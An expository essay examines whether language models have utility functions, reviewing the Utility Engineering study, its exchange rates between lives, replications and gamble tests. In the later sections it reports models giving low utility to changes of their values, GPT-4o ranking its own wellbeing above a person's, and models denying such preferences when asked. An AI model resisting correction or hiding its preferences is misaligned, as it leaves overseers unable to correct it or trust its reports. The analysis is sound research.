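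Once the options are fixed, transitivity can rule out most possible sets of choices. Five options make ten pairs, and each pair has two possible strict choices, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of choices. Each transitive set corresponds to a ranking from best to worst, and there are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings. An agent that chose by tossing coins would produce a transitive set about 12 per cent of the time.

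| Options | Pairs | Possible sets of choices | Transitive sets | Share transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

In the row for three options, two of the eight sets are cycles, one running from A to B to C and the other running the opposite way, so a random triple has a one in four chance of being cyclic. Five options contain ten triples, so choosing by coin toss would produce 2.5 cyclic triples on average.

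A ranking can also be used to predict new choices. If an agent picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, transitivity implies its choices on the other six pairs. An agent that chose by coin toss and happened to make the same four choices would match all six predictions one time in 64. Held-out accuracy is based on the same reasoning. It is the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly, and a high score is evidence that the choices have structure.

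But these new pairs contain only the original five options. Transitivity allows a sixth option to rank above all five, below all five, or in any of the four gaps between them. The fitted function has no number for it, so to predict where it will rank, we need some idea of why the first five are ranked as they are.

### Passing the test for any reason at all

Any system that scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score will have transitive preferences, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. This holds whether the score measures how much good an option does or how many letters are in its description.

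A system whose choices are perfectly transitive behaves as if it gave each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternative. This is a substantive finding about a language model, because the model reads both options together and could easily judge each in light of the other. But we can't infer from transitivity what the score measures.

Adding gambles does not solve the problem. A system could count the letters in the name of each outcome and average the counts using the stated probabilities. Given a choice between "cake" for certain and an even chance of "nap" or "hypothermia", it would take the gamble, because the gamble averages 7 letters and "cake" has 4. This system satisfies all four axioms, so it maximises expected utility, with word length as its utility function.

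Confusion is more likely when several plausible scores happen to correlate. Suppose a researcher asks about the four options below, each scored out of ten for how kind its description sounds.

| Option | Description | People saved | Kindness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nurses lovingly care for 400 gravely ill children, who all recover | 400 | 9 |
| B | Neighbours shelter 90 people from a deadly storm | 90 | 7 |
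| C | A crew drags 12 people out of a burning factory | 12 | 4 |
| D | A guard shoots a gunman who was about to kill 3 hostages | 3 | 1 |

Three systems answer in different ways. A lifesaving system estimates how many people each option would save and picks the option with the higher estimate. A wording system picks the kinder-sounding description. A table system looks up the pair in a stored list of six answers copied from another machine, and if the pair isn't on the list, it picks the first option.

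All three systems make the same choices on all six pairs. They choose A over everything else, B over C and D, and C over D. A utility function that assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 to A, B, C and D fits all three systems perfectly.

The researcher now adds option E, "Officers slaughter infected herds, which prevents 2,000 deaths from disease", with a kindness score of 0, and asks each system to choose between A and E. The lifesaving system picks E, and the wording system picks A. The table system picks whichever option comes first, so asking in both orders distinguishes it from the other two.

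Before asking, the researcher might have noticed that the fitted utilities rise with the number of people saved, and predicted E. That prediction would have been right for the lifesaving system and wrong for the wording system. A colleague who noticed that the utilities rise with kindness would have made the opposite prediction. The four utilities support both predictions equally well. The researchers disagree about how the system arrives at its choices.

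### Behaviourists and realists

Whether the three systems have the same utility function depends on what it means to have one. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, contrast two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs only redescribe behaviour, so having a utility function just means choosing as if one had it. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly. They usually take them to be inner states that cause choices.

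Behaviourism once dominated both psychology and economics. It lost its dominance in psychology after Noam Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner's account of language in 1959. Children learning to talk almost never make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce, so psychologists had to make claims about how children's minds work. Economists had less reason to give up behaviourism. As late as 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics", in which choices are the only admissible evidence and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

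An advantage of this view is that the behaviourist makes no claims about things nobody has measured. The lifesaving, wording and table systems made the same choices on the first six pairs, so for the behaviourist they have the same utility function over A to D, and there is nothing more to ask until their choices differ.

Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. New kinds of evidence can also become available, as when physicists built instruments that could detect the Higgs boson. Economists could likewise use people's statements and physiological responses as well as their choices. The argument is stronger for language models, because researchers can record every activation and would have little reason to ignore that evidence on principle.

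A separate objection is that representing an agent as having certain utilities doesn't show that it has them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

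A defender could reply that such a mind is impossible, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds a psychological assumption the theorem doesn't contain. If it is a factual claim about people, it needs evidence, and much of the evidence is against it. If it is true by definition, "utility" names a pattern of choices rather than the desire we wanted to understand.

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a similar difficulty about beliefs. Someone who maximises expected utility with probabilities p can also be described as having degrees of belief b = 9p + 1, which run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If she gives rain a probability of one half, then on this second description her degree of belief is 5.5 in rain and 5.5 in no rain. These add up to 11, more than the 10 for certainty, so the beliefs break the laws of probability. But if she weights each utility by b −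 1, every weight is nine times the original probability, so she makes the same choices. Her choices therefore can't show which description is true of her, or whether either is.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) starts with probabilities and utilities and uses them to justify a ranking of options, instead of deriving utilities from preferences. A theory of this kind can explain a choice by a utility without circularity, but we then need some other way to find out what an agent's utilities are.

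### What each view predicts

The Holmes example is less of a problem for behaviourists than it seems, because it doesn't show that they predict behaviour badly. Meacham and Weisberg take Holmes's preferences to encode his dispositions to behave, and they keep all of these the same after the blow, so someone who knew the dispositions would predict everything he does while being wrong about his desires. Zynda's two descriptions never disagree about a choice, so they don't count against behaviourist predictions either. Both examples are still good evidence that "utility" in the theorem need not refer to anything in the mind.

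In practice, however, nobody knows all of an agent's dispositions. We have seen six choices and want to know about a seventh.

The behaviourist can reply by running more varied tests. Option E separated the lifesaving system from the wording system, and reversing the order exposed the table. The researcher could also reword option A to sound cold and clinical, or tell the systems that the nurses' hospital has closed. Varied tests can even rule out some mechanisms. A table that covered every pair of 1,000 options would need 499,500 entries, and one for every pair of short English descriptions would be too large to build, so a system that keeps giving sensible answers to descriptions nobody has written before isn't looking up its answers in a table.

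This reply shows that behavioural evidence can sometimes separate the three systems. Realists can point out that we thought of option E only because we suspected a system might be responding to wording. But a behaviourist can use such suspicions to invent tests without believing they describe anything real.

Behaviourists have a harder time with situations that nobody can stage beforehand, such as a system gaining so much control that its owners can no longer correct it. To predict from earlier tests what the system would do then, we have to make an assumption about causes, that whatever produced the earlier choices will still be operating. The realist can say that the lifesaving system will keep favouring larger numbers of survivors as long as its estimates keep driving its choices, and can then ask what might interfere. Someone who relies only on the pattern of past choices has no basis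 for choosing between two predictions that both fit it.

Realism doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people know cockroaches are harmless, but would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. A forecaster who correctly identified that belief would still mispredict their behaviour, because something else also influences it. An AI system could likewise have a real internal ranking that governs only some of what it does.

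The level of description also matters. Dietrich and List defend mental states but argue that economists should not replace them with brain processes. Similarly, a record of every activation in a language model explains little by itself. The realist needs to find something in the activations that acts as a utility. Across many questions, it should rise and fall with how inclined the system is to choose each option.

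### Evidence that would count

A behaviourist and a realist who wanted to make forecasts could collect much of the same evidence, though the behaviourist would treat it as more behaviour to summarise and the realist would use it to narrow down the causes.

One kind is stability under variation. The lifesaving system's ranking should stay the same under any change of wording, order or labels that doesn't alter the number of people saved. If "Nurses lovingly care for" becomes "Staff isolate and inject", the wording system may rank option A lower. But a ranking should change when relevant facts do. If the researcher says that the hospital has closed, the lifesaving system should stop choosing A. A system that still picked A would look stable in a test that only reworded the options. The most informative tests therefore include both changes that should affect the ranking and changes that shouldn't.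 Several groups have tried rewording and reordering options for language models, with mixed results.

A system may give stable answers about its preferences without acting on them. To test whether it does act on them, a researcher can give it a task in which it can bring about one of the outcomes, without asking which it prefers. The task could be to divide a fund between a children's hospital and a programme to control disease in cattle. If utilities fitted to the system's earlier answers predict how it divides the money, they have predicted something new. The lifesaving system might still fail this test, but a failure is hard to interpret if the owner's instructions already determine how to spend the money, because an obedient system would follow them whatever it preferred. The task therefore has to leave the decision to the system, as some of the experiments on language models' actions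 try to do.

The remaining kind of evidence is an internal state that causes the choices. A quantity inside a network might correlate with the fitted utilities but have no influence on the output, like the unused world model in Shah's example. To test for influence, researchers have to change the quantity and see whether the choices change, as they attempt to do in steering experiments on language models.

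Suppose the researcher lowers the lifesaving system's internal estimate for option A from 400 to 2. A now loses to B, C and D, so three answers change together. The table system has no such number. The researcher can change its entry for A and C so that it picks C, but it will still pick A over B and B over C, which creates a cycle. A shared internal score explains why many choices change together, and it predicts how they will change after the next edit. The researcher would still have to check that the system uses this score when it spends the fund, and not only when it answers questions.

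## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

To test whether a language model chooses as if it had a utility function, researchers have to list the options, collect many choices between them, and see how well a single numerical scale reproduces those choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 outcomes and 23 models. They concluded that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models become more capable.

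### Collecting the choices

The 500 outcomes are short, varied descriptions. In some, the model gets something, such as a kayak or a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, it does work, such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel. Others describe events in the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. In each question, the model sees two descriptions, labelled A and B, and is told to answer with only the letter of the "implied state of the world" it would prefer.

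A model's answer depends partly on chance and sometimes on which option comes first. The researchers therefore ask about each pair twenty times, ten times in each order, at temperature 1. If the model picks a fall in poverty over a kayak in 19 of the 20 answers, they record a preference of 95 per cent. They collect each answer independently, so the model can't make its answers agree by looking back at earlier ones.

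Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so the researchers ask about only 8,965 pairs, or 7 per cent. An algorithm chooses these pairs in rounds. It first compares each outcome with two others picked at random and fits a rough scale to the answers. It then looks for pairs that are close together on this scale and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. Comparing outcomes that are far apart, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, adds little information. The algorithm asks about 500 such close pairs, fits the scale again and repeats the process until it has used up its budget. The researchers test the finished scale on other pairs, drawn at random.

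### The Thurstonian model

An ordinary utility function gives each outcome one number, so it can't describe a model that picks the kayak over a horse in 14 answers out of 20. A random utility model can, because it lets each option's utility vary by chance. Mazeika and colleagues use a version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). It is as if the model drew one number from each option's curve every time it answered, and picked the option with the higher number. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, so the probability that the model picks x over y is

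P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out below z.

Suppose the utility of x has a mean of 1.0, the utility of y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.8 and the variances add up to 1, so the model picks x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2, they would add up to 4, so we would divide 0.8 by the square root of 4, and the model would pick x only about 66 per cent of the time.

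The scale is fitted by adjusting the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The formula predicts that the model will pick the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time, so the fit fails if the model's preferences form a cycle. For example, if a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak, each in 14 answers out of 20, any set of means gets at least one of these pairs wrong.

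The Thurstonian means are fitted to choices between sure outcomes, so they are not quite von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. The gap between two means measures how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other, but a reliable choice need not reflect a strong preference. Someone who always picks eleven dollars over ten may care little about the extra dollar. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles separately.

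### Firmer choices, fewer cycles and a better fit

The researchers tested 18 open models, from families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All date from 2024 or earlier. The paper uses the word "scale", but its graphs compare models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. In a later version for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to random answers for comparison.

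| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU score, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |
| Cyclic triples | about 2.5% | about 33% | −0.79 |

Confidence is the share of the twenty answers that went to the more popular option. Random answers usually score above 50 per cent because twenty coin tosses seldom split evenly. On average, the more common side gets about 59 per cent of the tosses, so the figure of 58.7 per cent is what chance should produce.

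Held-out accuracy is the most informative of the three. The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, which is enough to match a lot of noise. But fitting noise doesn't help predict new pairs, and for random answers the held-out accuracy is no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o's 92 per cent therefore reflects real structure in its answers, though it still leaves errors on roughly 10,000 of the 124,750 pairs. The score also depends only on which option the model picks more often, so if the fitted utilities give an outcome a 55 per cent chance and the model picks it every time, the prediction counts as correct.

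Mazeika and colleagues write that the share of cyclic triples falls below 1 per cent in the largest models. But the conference version of their paper gives GPT-4o's value as −1.61. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as the graph's label indicates, the share is about 2.5 per cent. The same conversion gives 33 per cent for random answers, when coin tosses should make only a quarter of triples cyclic, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. The downward trend across models is clear either way.

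Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 200,000 cycles among 500 outcomes, and the theorem about utility functions requires that there be none. The damage is limited, because when a model rates three outcomes about equally, its answers are close to coin tosses and will sometimes form a cycle by chance. The Thurstonian model allows for such cycles. But the results are then statistical. They show that a utility function describes the answers well, and a theorem about perfectly consistent agents doesn't establish what follows from a good fit.

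The trend with capability could come partly from a general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. MMLU is itself a test in which models read several options and answer with a letter, so a weak model that misreads the options or loses track of the labels will do badly on it and also give noisy answers to the preference questions. Mazeika and colleagues take the trend to show that values emerge as models grow, but their paper has no test that separates the two explanations.

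Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, independently repeated the fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four smaller sets of outcomes. Three describe numbers of lives saved, one among people of different religions, one among people of different countries and one among animals of different species. The fourth consists of policy proposals. Across the 28 combinations of model and set, held-out accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent and never fell below 88.9 per cent.

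High accuracy is easier to achieve when the options contain numbers, because a model that prefers more lives to fewer will be predictable. Accuracy was lowest on the policy proposals, which have no such shortcut, but it was still 92.1 per cent. The good fit therefore extends beyond the 2024 models and the original 500 outcomes. The newer models give little further evidence of a trend, because they all do about equally well. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 93.6 per cent, and the best average was 95.6.

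### What a forced answer hides

Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. But their own definition of completeness allows indifference, so a model that was indifferent between all outcomes would satisfy it while having the lowest possible confidence. Completeness fails only if the model neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them, and a single forced choice can't reveal such a gap. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might have these gaps in principle, but their method would record them as splits near 50 per cent, or as whatever else the model does when it has to name a letter.

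When GPT-4o has no firm preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". A model that answers "A" all ten times in each order picks each outcome ten times, so it looks indifferent after averaging over the two orders.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment by arguing that always naming the same letter is how models express indifference when the question doesn't allow them to say so. In their example, GPT-4o chooses the car over 1,000 dollars and chooses 10,000 dollars over the car, regardless of the order of the options. At 3,000 dollars, it answers "A" in both orders. The fixed letter therefore appears at the middle amount, where we would expect the two options to be about equally attractive. They also found that, across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict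 held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

The example shows that GPT-4o responds to the amounts, but we would see the same results if the model had a preferential gap. The three amounts are too far apart to tell. Thornley's test of slightly improving one option would help. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at 2,500 and at 3,500 dollars, that would point to a gap.

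Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options would improve the fit even if its preference for a letter had nothing to do with indifference, so the better fit doesn't settle whether the two are related. Suppose a model's score for its preferred outcome is 1 point higher than for the alternative, but the letter "A" adds 3 points to whichever outcome it labels. At temperature 1, the model picks the preferred outcome 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, whereas without the extra points for "A" it would be 73 per cent. Averaging improves the fit because it removes most of the bias and keeps the preferred outcome ahead, but it also makes a definite preference look like near-indifference. It is therefore a good way to find the order of the outcomes, but a weaker way to measure how strongly a model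 prefers one to another.

The questions are also hypothetical, and some involve things a language model can't use, such as a kayak or a fry cook's food. The answers have no consequences, so these are stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say so, although they sometimes call the preferences "revealed" when describing their robustness checks. In a separate test, models answered freely instead of naming a letter, but those answers had no consequences either.

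### Robustness checks and personas

The researchers tested whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the question by changing one feature at a time for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also put the question at the end of a long software task that included a bug report and some code. The utilities fitted after each of these changes correlated highly with the original ones. Changing the temperature barely changed the fitted means, with correlations above 0.99.

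These checks make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one prompt. The translations are especially good evidence, because a system that responded to the sound of particular English words would have trouble producing the same ranking in Korean and Arabic. But every variation still makes the model choose between two one-line descriptions, so the checks can't show what would happen if the question allowed other answers or said more about the situation. The correlation over hundreds of outcomes can also be high even if a few of them change a lot, because some comparisons, such as a cure for a disease against an asteroid impact, will come out the same way in almost any version.

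The utilities do change a great deal with the persona in the prompt. The researchers also told a model that it was a particular American politician, and then asked the usual questions. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. The utilities that the paper attributes to GPT-4o are those of its default persona, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. For many purposes that is the right persona to study, since it is the one most users meet. But anyone who uses these utilities to forecast the model's behavior has to assume that it will still be playing the assistant in the situation they are forecasting.

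### Exchange rates between lives

The results that attracted the most attention were about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues gave models outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries are saved from a terminal illness, and fitted utilities in the usual way. For each country X, they then drew a curve through the utilities of saving N people:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

The logarithm means that going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The parameter a_X sets how quickly utility rises with the number of people, and b_X is the utility of saving one person. An exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of people at which two countries' utilities are equal.

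Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States both have a = 0.5, and Japan's b is higher by 1.15. N Americans have the same utility as one Japanese person when 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N = 10, so the model is as likely to choose ten Americans as one Japanese person. If the variances are 0.5 each, it chooses the Japanese person over a single American about seven times in eight.

The paper reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model valued lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India most, and those in France, Germany, Britain and the United States least. In a comparison by religion, it valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christian lives. In another experiment, which used years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to the paper, the model may deny such preferences when asked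 about them directly.

The calculation magnifies small differences in utility. In the example, a gap of 1.15 between the curves produces a rate of ten to one, and half that gap produces about three to one. If a change in wording moved the utilities by half a point, it might barely affect a correlation over the whole list, but it would change the rate threefold.

A single rate is also a simplification if the curves have different slopes. If one country has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another has a = 0.4 and b = 1, then one life in the second country is worth 7.4 in the first, but a hundred lives in the second are worth only 294, or about 2.9 each.

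The figure of ten to one describes the point at which GPT-4o's one-letter answers split evenly. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o, if it were advising a government on an evacuation, would leave ten Americans behind to rescue one Japanese citizen. A real request would come with instructions, facts about the people involved and usually a chance to explain the answer, and any of these could matter more than the preference found in the forced choices.

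It is also unclear how the model interprets the question. The prompt calls the options "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't say that choosing one group means the other group dies. A model could read it as a question about which piece of news is better. If it assumes that Americans with the illness would probably have been treated anyway, a recovery in Nigeria is better news, even if the model values every life equally. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem as a limitation. Their prompts don't specify a baseline, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured.

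### Attempts to repeat the exchange rates

Soon after the paper appeared, a reader ran the released code with a different template, in which each option stated both who would be saved and who would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the rates still weren't exactly one to one. The reader also found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, a mistake models don't seem to make when asked to compare the two sums directly. In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the option added that "you" were an AI assistant. This casts doubt on the claim that GPT-4o is selfish, because the model may not have taken "you" to mean itself.

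The researchers answered that the new template describes different states of the world, so they would expect different utilities. They had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", which made little difference to the results. Both replies are reasonable, but in the first the researchers concede that the rates depend on details that a reader of the headline would consider irrelevant. In the same exchange, they reported that the rates move much closer to one to one when a model reasons before it answers, and suggested that the original rates might reflect something like a snap judgement. Many current models reason before answering, so the rates for quick answers may be a poor guide to how those models would answer.

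Similarly, research on models' apparent cultural preferences found that answers on a rating scale can change a great deal when the scale includes a neutral option, and presented this as context for the exchange rates. A forced choice between lives has no neutral option, so a model can't answer that the two groups matter equally.

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and added comparisons by race and sex. Nearly all of the models again had unequal rates. The exception was Grok 4 Fast, which was roughly egalitarian, and Arctotherium suspected that its developer had intended this. The blog post hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its method has the same ambiguities as the original, but it is still useful evidence that unequal rates are not specific to GPT-4o. Together, the reruns suggest that many models favour some groups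 in quick forced choices, and that how strongly they do so depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### From a good fit to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They contrast this with the view that a model's preferences are random or merely repeat biases in its training data. In February 2025 they concluded that the results suggest "genuine internal utilities". The conference version omits "genuine" but otherwise makes the same claim.

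Besides the fit, they base this conclusion on their tests with gambles, with events that lead to other events and with free-form answers, and on linear probes that predict utilities from a model's activations. The fit itself is evidence that the answers aren't random. Over a long and varied list of outcomes, one ranking predicts most of the choices that a capable model makes in its default persona, and the ranking survives translation and relabelling. This would have surprised many people in 2024.

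The fit doesn't show why the model ranks the outcomes as it does. A utility function would have fit both the lifesaving system and the wording system perfectly on their first four options. The translations count against the crudest versions of the wording system, but other explanations remain. The researchers also found that the more capable two models are, the more similar their utilities tend to be, and they suggest that this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, one possible explanation is that a capable model uses its knowledge of which outcomes people generally consider better to give the answer expected of an assistant. Its answers would then be consistent, and would become more so as its knowledge improved.

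Mazeika and colleagues could fairly reply that an assistant trying to give the expected answer would not value one Japanese life at ten American ones. This reply makes the exchange rates more important to their argument than they first appear, but it is weaker if the rates shrink once the model reasons or the question states who dies.

The difference between a ranking of answers and a goal is clearest in the paper's test of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people change its values. The researchers added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things is reversed in the future. More capable models tended to give lower utility to reversals of their strongest preferences. The paper describes such models as "increasingly opposed" to having their values changed. But giving low utility to a described change is different from trying to prevent it, and the researchers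 say the result doesn't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

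## How language models choose between gambles

Expected utility theory describes how an agent handles risk, so a consistent ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to show that an agent follows it. Suppose an agent's utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1. An even gamble between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers a certain $50. A second agent, with utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1, would make all the same choices between sure sums but would take the gamble.

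A third agent might rank the sums in the same order but have no utility function for gambles. Suppose it prefers $50 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $100, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $100 to a 25 per cent chance of $50. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option from the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the agent to choose the same way both times. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of $50 to be above 0.8, and the second requires it to be below 0.8. This example closely resembles Allais's lottery tickets. To detect the inconsistency, a test has to offer a choice between a certain prize and a larger but riskier one, then offer the same choice with both chances of winning reduced by the same proportion.

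### Stated and implied odds

Mazeika and colleagues tested models on two kinds of gamble. Some stated their odds, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0. Others only implied them. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is in effect a gamble over which Democrat wins. The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's forced choices, as they had for sure outcomes, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. For both kinds of gamble, the difference between the two was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. For implied odds, the correlation between this difference and MMLU score was −0.68.

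The result for implied odds is useful because the model can't get it right by multiplying numbers given in the question. But the weighted average needs a probability for each candidate, so a mismatch may come from the probabilities rather than the utilities.

A falling average error is also a weak test of independence. Almost any sensible agent places a gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes, which limits how large the error can be. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, an agent that places an even gamble between them at 0.35 instead of 0.5 is off by only 0.15. An average error of that size could easily include a systematic bias towards certainty, of the kind Allais described.

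A deeper problem is that the fitted numbers need not agree with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which come from choices between gambles, because the fitted numbers measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another.

Suppose a model weighs gambles exactly as the theorem requires, with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for the three sums, but gives noisy answers. Suppose also that, because of this noise, each option's fitted mean is three times the square of its expected utility, and every option has a variance of 0.5.

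| Option | Expected utility | Mean fitted from noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even gamble on $0 or $100 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $50 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| $100 | 1 | 3 |

This model picks $50 over the gamble about 63 per cent of the time, and between any two options it more often picks the one with the higher expected utility. But the fitted means for $0 and $100 average 1.5, twice the gamble's fitted mean, so the model would do badly on the test even though its usual choices satisfy all four axioms.

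If every gamble's fitted utility equalled the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the model would usually choose the gamble with the higher expected utility. A low error is therefore good evidence that a model's choices follow expected utility, while a high error may only mean that noise is a poor measure of the model's attitude to risk. The trend with model size is ambiguous for the same reason, since larger models may be closer to satisfying the axioms, or the noise in their answers may simply be a better measure of their attitude to risk. A more direct test would find the odds at which a model chooses equally often between $50 and a chance of $100, then use the resulting utility to predict its choices between other gambles.

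### Means and ends

An agent that maximises expected utility should also value a situation for what it is likely to lead to. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 two-step processes, each with two starting situations and two endings. One starting situation might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers found the values for the two endings that best fit the model's utilities for all four situations, then measured the remaining error.

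The fit was better for more capable models. When the researchers replaced the realistic odds with unrealistic ones, the fit stayed poor. This control shows that the good fit doesn't come from the flexibility of the method. The utilities follow real-world links between situations.

Mazeika and colleagues take this to suggest "the emergence of goal-directed planning". But the model only compares descriptions of situations in the test, and doesn't plan anything. People generally approve of studying for an exam because it helps them pass. A model could learn this approval from their writing and rate studying highly without working out that it helps people pass. A better test of whether the model derives the value of a means from its end would use invented causes and effects, explained in the prompt.

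### Risk aversion in a portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster estimated utilities from risky choices directly. Each of their portfolios had an expected return μ, between 2 and 18 per cent, and a standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the return might vary, between 10 and 55 per cent. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. Since μ² + σ² is the average of the squared return, this is the expected utility of an agent whose utility for a return of x per cent is x − βx². They also assumed that the logarithm of the odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B is κ(V_A − V_B), where κ measures how sharply the model responds to a difference in value. For open models they read these odds from the logits, and for most proprietary ones they estimated them by asking each question many times.

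Suppose gamble A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, while gamble B has an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. B's expected return is higher by 7 and its μ² + σ² is higher by 919, so the formula predicts that a model will choose B only if its β is below 7/919, or about 0.0076. The estimated β was 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which is therefore predicted to choose B, and 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, which is predicted to choose A. All twelve models in the study had a positive β.

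The formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the seven open models' logits on pairs of portfolios that the researchers had selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 per cent on pairs drawn at random. The formula also can't hold for all returns. With Ministral's β, utility peaks at a return of about 44 per cent, beyond which a higher return would lower utility. The formula is best treated as a summary of choices within the tested range.

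The models did well whenever the content of the question settled the answer. Every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Four models had no preference cycles in the triples tested, and the least consistent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was transitive in 86 per cent of them.

Irrelevant features sometimes affected the models' choices very strongly. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one letter. In the test that added a clearly worse third portfolio, Google's Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.12 out of 1. For a single question, that score would mean that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed about fifteenfold. The condition it failed is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing gambles.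 Buchanan and Foster did not test that axiom.

They argue that favouring a letter has no economic consequences because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix contradicts this. Among the open models, the letter never decided the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it decided 14 per cent of choices that traded one against the other. When the portfolios were about equally valuable according to the formula, it decided 42 per cent.

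Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method could recover a utility function that they had trained into a model. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001, and another as if β were 0.0045. On portfolio pairs that the models hadn't seen in training, the method estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but their own standard errors put both well outside. The misses are still small in practical terms, at 13 per cent and about 1 per cent.

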